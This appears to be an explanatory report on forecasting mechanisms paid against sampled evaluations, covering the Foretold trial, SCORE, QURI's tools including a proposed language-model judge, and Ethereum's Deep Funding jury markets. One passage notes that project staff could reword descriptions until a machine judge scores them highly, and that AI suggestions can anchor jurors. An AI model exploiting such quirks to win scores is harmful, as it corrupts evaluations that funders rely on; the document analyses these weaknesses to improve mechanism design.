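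Using fewer forecasters might save more. Most of the network forecasters' improvement on the priors came from the first two forecasts. If each of the 19 people made one forecast per claim at equal cost, the first two would together cost about 13% as much as a judgment. Even if those two forecasts provided only half of the improvement, the benefit-cost ratio would be above 3.

The organisers offered several explanations for why the first two predictions helped so much, and whether anyone could repeat the result depends on which of them apply. The first person to forecast most claims was also one of the best participants, and an organiser repeating the experiment would have to identify such a person in advance. Averaging two or three distributions may already have added most of the missing uncertainty, in which case a simple statistical correction might provide much of the same benefit for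 free. Or later forecasters may have stayed too close to the aggregate on their screens, in which case hiding it would make their forecasts more useful.

### How much the trial can show

The judge evaluated eight of ten claims, so forecasters could expect scores on most of their work. The trial therefore hardly tested whether people are still careful when the judge examines only one item in ten or one in a hundred.

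Pay may also have mattered less than it would in a larger system, because participants were motivated mostly by how interesting the questions were and only secondarily by the payout. Getting people to forecast several hundred dull claims would depend much more on money. The organisers doubled the payments after seeing the results because the scoring had proved too harsh. This was too late to affect the forecasts, but it suggests that the original terms would not have kept people coming back.

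A far larger programme, SCORE, showed that people can forecast usefully when most of their forecasts will never be checked. Funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, it assessed whether published findings in the social and behavioural sciences would hold up on new data. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), SCORE drew claims from 3,900 papers, and researchers tried to replicate findings from 164 of them, or about 4%. About half replicated. Two teams collected human forecasts, one through prediction markets and the other through structured group discussion, and their best measures were right 78% and 76% of the time. The teams had only 37 independent replications to check against, so each figure has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. None of the three automated methods was consistently effective.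 SCORE is not a clean test of pay based on random checks, because the team running the markets also planned to use peer prediction, according to *Replication Markets* (2020). SCORE's forecasters were also predicting new experiments, whereas those on Foretold had to predict one person's opinion.

The Foretold result rests on eight judgments from one book. The organisers disclosed in *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* that they had run two similar but smaller earlier trials, with about a tenth of the total forecasting effort, in which the aggregate predicted Van Nostrand's evaluations poorly. Low effort could plausibly explain those failures. However, if the first two predictions provide most of the benefit, a small effort should have been nearly enough. The two findings are consistent if the success depended on one or two unusually good forecasters, which would make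 it harder to reproduce.

The network forecasters did better than the crowdworkers on every claim, but the trial cannot show whether they were more skilled. The gap itself is probably real. If the groups were equally good and there were eight claims, the network forecasters would do better on all of them by luck only once in 256 times. The two groups' 95% confidence intervals overlapped for most of the trial, but those intervals include differences in difficulty between claims, which affected both groups alike. The crowdworkers may have done worse for several reasons besides skill. They spent less effort and did not know that Van Nostrand had chosen the claims and would judge them. They earned about $15 an hour, with a $35 bonus for the top three, and such a bonus encourages overconfidence. They also didn't use the more complex distributions that protect a forecaster from large losses.

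A commenter suggested that the network forecasters may also have shared some of Van Nostrand's biases, but expected this to explain only a small part of their success.

Van Nostrand's access to the comments is a more direct problem, because forecasters chose which evidence to show her and the same evidence had shaped their forecasts. Removing their opinions from the comments helped only partly. One forecaster thought the claim about Britain's legal climate was more likely true than not, because the English Civil War and the Glorious Revolution had curbed arbitrary power and strengthened merchants, but found part of the claim hard to judge. The edited comment still cited the two revolutions but omitted the doubt, so a reader could easily guess which way the forecaster leaned. The organisers called this a possible "self-fulfilling prophecy" and considered repeating the trial on questions with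 known answers, without showing the judge any comments.

She informally estimated that the comments saved her between zero and one hour per claim. An organiser who withholds the comments so that they don't influence the evaluation also loses this benefit, which Gooen called amplification in 2018.

### Sharing and the choice of questions

The scoring rule discouraged people from writing those comments, because sharing a good source improved the aggregate they were paid to beat. Everyone had to find the same facts separately. Several participants wrote detailed comments anyway, perhaps because they knew Van Nostrand would read them, but they explained only their own reasoning and did not work together.

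The organisers considered showing each comment to a random half of the forecasters and paying its writer according to how much better that half then predicted. This would also reward people who are good at research but bad at expressing beliefs as distributions, a skill that takes practice. But with 19 participants, each half would have only nine or ten people, so one strong forecaster could easily outweigh the effect of a comment.

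The organisers also worried that the questions easiest to delegate to forecasters might be the ones that matter least. They imagined a venture capitalist who asks a crowd to predict which startups he would fund. The crowd could answer "no investment" every time and be right 99 times in 100, but its predictions would be nearly useless because they would miss the one company that would have earned more than the rest of the portfolio combined. Weighting claims by importance, as the trial did, doesn't solve this, because nobody knows beforehand which company should get the most weight.

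Important questions can also be hard to delegate because nobody has worked out how to ask them. The organisers gave the example of what it would mean for a self-improving AI to remain aligned with human aims when people cannot reliably reason about systems smarter than themselves. A commenter added that some questions need specialist knowledge, a long exchange to establish what the asker wants, or intuitions that are hard to communicate. In the trial, the organisers found no relation between a claim's importance and how hard it was to predict. This is weak evidence about important questions in general, because Van Nostrand took all the claims from one book and chose ones she could check.

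### More than hiring researchers?

The main objection in the comments on Part 1 was that the method might be "amplification" only in the trivial sense that having employees is. Someone with 100 questions could hire ten people to research ten each and pay them according to how valuable their research seems. Grading research is usually much easier than doing it, so the employer needn't investigate the questions personally. An employer can also reward a clear explanation, or a researcher who points out that the employer is biased. A PAES rewards forecasters only for matching the judge, so they have no reason to mention such a bias. The commenter thought this restriction made sense mainly for employers who don't trust themselves to grade research fairly. The commenter also didn't think that forecasting necessarily saves time, since an employer can grade a random sample of reports.

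Gooen conceded much of this, agreeing that hiring people could count as amplification. Gooen was also unsure about the word "amplification" and had considered "proliferation". Forecasting systems are less flexible, and Gooen expected them to be relatively expensive in the short term. Their advantage would come from standardisation, which lets forecasters see the current aggregate, learn from it and compete to improve it. It also lets organisers measure accuracy and calibration in ways that are hard to apply to free-form reports. Another commenter proposed reserving "amplification" for methods that are clearly more efficient and also scale. An example would be a group that could check 100 claims ten times as fast as the original researcher and then check 1,000 without needing a management structure.

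By that standard, the 2019 trial did not demonstrate amplification, because its forecasts cost more than the judge's own work and covered only two claims that she did not judge. The objection seems right for ten claims, and hiring a second researcher would have been simpler. Gooen's answer becomes stronger as the list grows. An employer with 1,000 reports still has to read them or trust their authors, whereas 1,000 forecasts can be combined automatically and their error rate can be estimated from the sample. The organisers did not run the comparison needed to test this answer, which would give hired researchers the same claims and budget.

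## Later work at QURI and the Deep Funding trials

In 2019 Gooen founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small non-profit that built forecasting and estimation tools for researchers. The Foretold experiment had used an outside judge who already had a tested way of checking claims in books. Nobody had an equally settled way of judging how much good a project or piece of research does, so QURI tried to develop one.

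### Scoring research by hand

Nuño Sempere, a researcher at QURI, began with Gooen's forum posts and projects. Sempere gave each one an intuitive rating, scored it from 0 to 4 on each element of a rubric, and combined the two into an estimate of its value. By this method, the estimation tool Guesstimate was worth more than everything else on the list combined. Excluding Guesstimate, Foretold was worth more than all the rest.

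A list this lopsided raises the same problem as the venture capitalist's one big success. A judge who samples a random tenth of the items has a 90% chance of missing the most important one.

Sempere next estimated the value of the first ten posts to win a prize on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about how to do the most good. The estimates were in "quality-adjusted research papers", where a particularly valuable paper counts as 1 and a good blog post as about a thousandth. The 80% intervals were wide, such as 0.04 to 0.8 papers for a review of AI safety charities and $100 to $350,000 for the donations moved by a conference in Boston. After readers pointed out errors, Sempere estimated an error rate of at least about 30%.

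Sempere argued that such estimates still allow comparisons, which is true for items that differ a hundredfold but not for items that differ by half. The ten estimates took 10 to 30 hours in total, and Sempere thought practice could reduce this to an hour or less per estimate.

Gooen commented that the larger aim was to scale in "non-human ways". With enough examples, QURI could open the scoring to volunteers and inexpensive hires in something like a prediction market. Analysts could then use the scores to build simple algorithms that estimate the value of many more documents, and machine learning could eventually take over. Gooen linked this plan to the 2018 proposal and added that it would be a significant obstacle if people couldn't produce good scores by hand, even with a lot of work. That seems right, because every later stage would depend on those scores.

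Relative value functions, which Gooen proposed in 2023, address part of the problem with wide intervals. An evaluator writes a function that takes any two items and returns a probability distribution for the ratio of their values, instead of listing a value for each item. Someone may have no idea whether a typical paper is worth $1,000 or $100,000 and still be confident that one paper is worth about twice as much as another. Separate intervals for the two papers would leave out that information. In a PAES, forecasters could submit such functions and a judge could compare randomly drawn pairs.

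### Machines as judges

Gooen had also considered postponing the judging until after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Forecasters would make predictions now about questions that are too hard to settle today. Such an AI might later judge those questions more accurately and cheaply than any present-day expert.

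Forecasters would wait a long time for a payment that might never come. A $10 reward in ten years is worth only $3 today to someone who expects a 50% chance of being paid and values a dollar in ten years at 60 cents now. Like a low sampling rate, that alone would reduce effort but not honesty. But the chance of payment may also depend on the answer. Suppose a forecaster thinks a piece of AI safety research has a 50% chance of proving valuable, and expects an 80% chance of payment if it does but only 40% if it doesn't, because the future would be less orderly. The research would then be valuable in two-thirds of the cases where the forecaster is paid, so the forecaster would do best by reporting 67% rather than 50%.

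In 2024 Gooen proposed a judge that organisers could use much sooner, a versioned language model with fixed instructions and tools. Forecasters would predict whether a named version of the system, averaged over 20 runs, will rate project X a failure in 2026. This would replace the question "Will people generally consider project X a failure in 2026?", whose answer depends on who gives it. Forecasters could test the system on invented news about the project, so its eventual verdict should rarely surprise them. Unlike Samantha, the system would not lose interest, but Gooen expected its judgment to get worse as the world moved on from its training data.

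One drawback of letting people test the machine judge in advance is that a project's staff could try different descriptions of their work until they found one that the system scored highly. Forecasters could also learn its quirks more exactly than they could learn a person's. A cheap machine judge also reduces the need for forecasters. If 20 runs cost a few dollars, the organiser can run the system on every item, and forecasts help only when people need the answer before the evidence is available.

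Language models already settle factual questions well. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company. The system wrote 1,499 questions about events in late 2025 and determined the answers in January 2026. Three copies of a Gemini 3 Pro agent searched the web for each answer, and an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 broke ties. An expert then checked 100 questions drawn at random and found two wrong answers and two questions that the system had answered but should have cancelled. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. At 13 minutes per question, checking all 1,499 would have taken the expert about 325 hours.

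These questions were easier to judge than a project's value, partly because the system drafted 14,073 questions and kept only those that its own checks rated as clear and "very certainly" resolvable by a machine. The remaining difficulties were practical, such as searching a sanctions database or confirming that an obscure event had not happened. The expert could find the errors because each question had an answer to look up. If a model rates a paper 7 out of 10 and an expert rates it 5, there is no such answer to show which rating is wrong.

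*Announcing RoastMyPost* (Gooen, 2025) introduced a QURI website where language models check blog posts for factual errors, fallacies, bad arithmetic and broken links. RoastMyPost is not a PAES because the models evaluate each post directly, without forecasting the result of another evaluation. Gooen described its rate of false alarms as significant and recommended using it to flag possible problems for a person to review.

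Some users found it helpful, but Aidan Kankyoku, who tried it on a long post, found that almost none of its flags justified an edit. The fallacy checker had flagged a view that the post itself was criticising, and the fact checker's output included the claim that farmed chickens outnumber farmed shrimp. Gooen thought this claim came from confusing the number killed with the number alive at one time.

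In June 2026 QURI stopped research and new development and went into maintenance mode. Gooen had accepted an AI safety job at Google DeepMind, and cited a shortage of money for computing and concern that advanced AI might arrive soon. Guesstimate and RoastMyPost continue to run, but QURI is closing Foretold, which had not worked for some time. QURI never ran a large PAES in which forecasters were paid to predict careful evaluations of projects.

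### How Deep Funding works

The largest trials of the mechanism come from Ethereum, a blockchain network whose software is mostly free and open source. Ethereum's programs rely on thousands of other programs, called dependencies, whose developers often receive nothing. Deep Funding tries to divide money among all of them. *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025) reports that the first version covered about 30 main projects and 5,000 dependencies, with $200,000 from Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin. No jury could assess so many projects, so competing AI models propose a share for each one and jurors compare only a small sample. The models that best match the jurors determine where the money goes.

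Buterin calls this approach "distilled human judgment". Coinlive's *From prediction markets to info finance*, a repost of Buterin's 2024 essay, starts from a judging process that a whole community trusts but that is slow and expensive, as Gooen did. Buterin adds that AI traders could make even a market with $10 of trading informative, because nobody has to pay a skilled person to study it. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, in *Deep Funding*, credit Buterin with the initial inspiration and do not mention Gooen, so Buterin and Gooen may have arrived at the mechanism separately. The organisers have since suggested using it for charity evaluation, with GiveWell's staff assessing 10 outcomes out of 100 and traders predicting the results for all 100, the same numbers as in Gooen's example of Samantha.

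The forecasts in Deep Funding are of three kinds:

- each main project's share of the credit for Ethereum;
- each main project's "originality", which is the part of its credit that it keeps;
- each dependency's share of whatever the main project passes on.

Suppose $350,000 is available and a main project has a 10% share, or $35,000. If its originality is 0.8, it keeps $28,000 and passes on $7,000 to its dependencies. A dependency with a quarter of the remaining credit gets $1,750.

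Jurors do not have to name such percentages. They see two projects and say which is more valuable and by how many times. If a juror says that A is worth r times as much as B, a model that gives them weights a and b has an error of

(ln(a/b) − ln r)²

Because the formula uses logarithms, the error is the same whether a model's ratio is double the juror's or half of it. Minimizing the sum of these errors over all comparisons gives the set of weights that best fits the jurors' answers. But squaring gives extreme answers a lot of influence. If a model rates two projects equally, a juror's ratio of 5 produces an error of 2.6, and a ratio of 999 produces an error of 48. Yeung and colleagues therefore chose the Huber loss for their market. It squares small errors, but for large ones the penalty grows only in proportion to the error.

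### From contest to market

The first rounds were contests with prizes for the most accurate models, which gave people a reason to enter several different models in the hope that one would happen to be right. Yeung and colleagues proposed a market instead, where traders stake money on the projects they know about and can ignore the rest.

Their market for originality scores solves the problem of unjudged items. Suppose jurors will score 10 projects out of 100. A dollar buys 100 tokens, one for each project. A token pays 10 cents if the jurors score its project and nothing if they don't, so the full set always pays back a dollar. Traders can split a token into an "up" part and a "down" part. If jurors give the project an originality of 0.8, the up part pays 8 cents and the down part 2. A trader who expects 0.8 should therefore value the up part at 0.8 of a token, whatever the chance that jurors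 score the project. If jurors score fewer projects, the token for each scored project pays more, which has the same effect as dividing a forecaster's pay by the sampling rate.

This works if jurors choose projects at random, as Yeung and colleagues assume in their derivation. But elsewhere they propose that jurors examine the projects with the most volatile prices, or those that someone has paid to have examined. The price then reflects the score jurors would give in the cases they examine, which may differ from the average across all cases. Suppose a project will score either 0.8 or 0.4, with equal probability, and jurors examine it 10% of the time if the score is high but 50% of the time if it is low, because low scores tend to come with public disputes. The right price for the up part is then 0.47 of a token, although the average score is 0.6. Traders could also create volatility to get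 a project examined. Paid checks may still deter manipulation, as Yeung and colleagues intend, but random checks would be needed for prices to match the average score.

Yeung and colleagues also hope that the market will correct the jurors' biases. If traders don't know who the jurors are, they can't predict those biases, so they should trade on a project's true value. Anonymity can hide one juror's fondness for a particular project, but traders still know what kind of people serve on the jury, and they can study its past decisions. One entrant did this for a May 2026 entry in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* (2026), comparing a first version with jury data from an earlier trial before producing a second.

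In a simpler contest in 2025, a crowd of donors acted as the judge. According to *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective*, model builders had 36 hours to predict how much each project would receive in a grants round, and the best three won $5,000, $3,000 and $2,000. Every project's total became known, so the forecasts could be checked against all the projects rather than a sample. The organisers hoped that winning models could later run "shadow rounds" for new projects without any donors.

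### What the jurors said

The first phase collected about 650 comparisons from 45 jurors in nine months, roughly 14 per juror. *Lessons from Building Verdict*, an account by the developer of the later jury app, reports that jurors disagreed 40% of the time about which of two projects was more valuable. When jurors gave a ratio between two projects' values, the median was 5, but the median ratio was only 1.8 in the weights that best fitted all the comparisons.

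The developer concluded that jurors exaggerated differences about threefold, but disagreement among jurors could explain much of the same gap. If two randomly chosen jurors disagree 40% of the time, the jury splits about 72 to 28 on a typical pair. Suppose every juror says "five times", but 28% favor the other project. The average of the logarithms is then (0.72 − 0.28) × ln 5, or about 0.71, which corresponds to a ratio of about 2. The fitted weights are therefore far closer together than any juror thinks they should be, even though no juror exaggerated. If this is what happened, teaching jurors to give smaller ratios would flatten the funding further.

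The same split limits how well any forecaster can do. Even a perfect model of the jury would predict a single juror's preference correctly only about 72% of the time. Organisers could reduce the noise by having several jurors judge each pair, but that requires more juror time, which is already scarce.

Jurors also couldn't see how their answers would affect the split of the money. One juror rated Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, as 999 times more valuable than Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. Combined with the other data, this rating gave Solidity about a quarter of all the money, and nobody knew whether the juror had intended that.

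The next round was part of Gitcoin Grants 24, run by a platform that funds open-source software. It had $350,000 to divide among 98 main projects and their dependencies. According to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, the process for deciding which projects could take part was "primarily algorithmic or model-based".

For this round the developer built Verdict, an app with project summaries, a button for skipping unfamiliar pairs and a simpler way to rate dependencies. Buterin publicised the launch in December 2025. After about three months, about 50 people had logged in and about 20 had finished. Most of the data came from people who had been asked personally, and almost all the dependency ratings came from sessions that Devansh Mehta, who led the programme, held with a project's maintainers, in person or on a call.

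Meanwhile, forecasting had become very cheap. For $10 to $15, an AI agent went through 13,099 pairings of a project with a possible dependency and discarded 79% as unused or indirect. On Foretold, forecasts had cost more than the judge's work. Deep Funding has almost the opposite problem, with plenty of predictions but too few judgments to test them.

The developer proposed that a project become eligible for funding only after someone associated with it has completed the jury process. This would produce at least 98 jurors who know the software well. Because they would also have money at stake in the result, they would at least have to be kept from rating their own projects.

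### Suggestions shown to jurors

To make judging easier, Verdict showed jurors an AI recommendation beside each pair, naming a winner and a ratio. The developer first tried simulating real jurors, but the simulations tended to pick whichever project came first and give a ratio of "five times" regardless of the projects. The final version therefore started from a set of weights made by David Gasquez, with instructions for the language model to depart from them less than 10% of the time. Each project's rank in those weights also determined the tone of its summary, the feature jurors liked most.

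In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, Gasquez, a model builder, describes entering an earlier round of the contest. The jurors who were supposed to test the models were therefore seeing advice based on one competitor's work. Such advice can change the models' scores even if the models stay the same. Suppose a juror would have said 2 without help, the app suggests 8, and the juror moves 30% of the way towards 8 on a logarithmic scale, to about 3. The squared error of a model that predicted 8 falls by half, from 1.9 to 0.9, while that of a rival that predicted the juror's original 2 rises from zero to 0.17.

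Ratings of dependencies were even more vulnerable to this problem. Maintainers saw a table that AI had already filled in with weights, and typically corrected 4 to 7 entries in a list of up to 70. Some corrections were substantive, such as raising the weight of a dependency that mattered for upcoming work the AI did not know about. But the same weights were also meant to supply the prediction market's opening prices. If nobody traded on a dependency and no maintainer edited its weight, its price and rating could match because both were the AI's original estimate.

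At least one contestant, Anas, noticed this and reasoned in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* that most jurors probably change only a few of the pre-filled weights. Anas therefore treated those weights as the strongest guide to what the jury would say. This was a sensible forecast under the contest's rules, but it predicts how people use a form, and it could score well even if the AI had misjudged which dependencies matter.

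The help may be worth keeping, because jurors said the summaries made them more confident about projects they barely knew. Organisers could still hide the recommendations and pre-filled weights for a random part of the sample and score the models only on that part. Comparing the answers given with and without the suggestions would also show how much the suggestions influence jurors. With only 20 jurors, both the model scores and this comparison would be rough.
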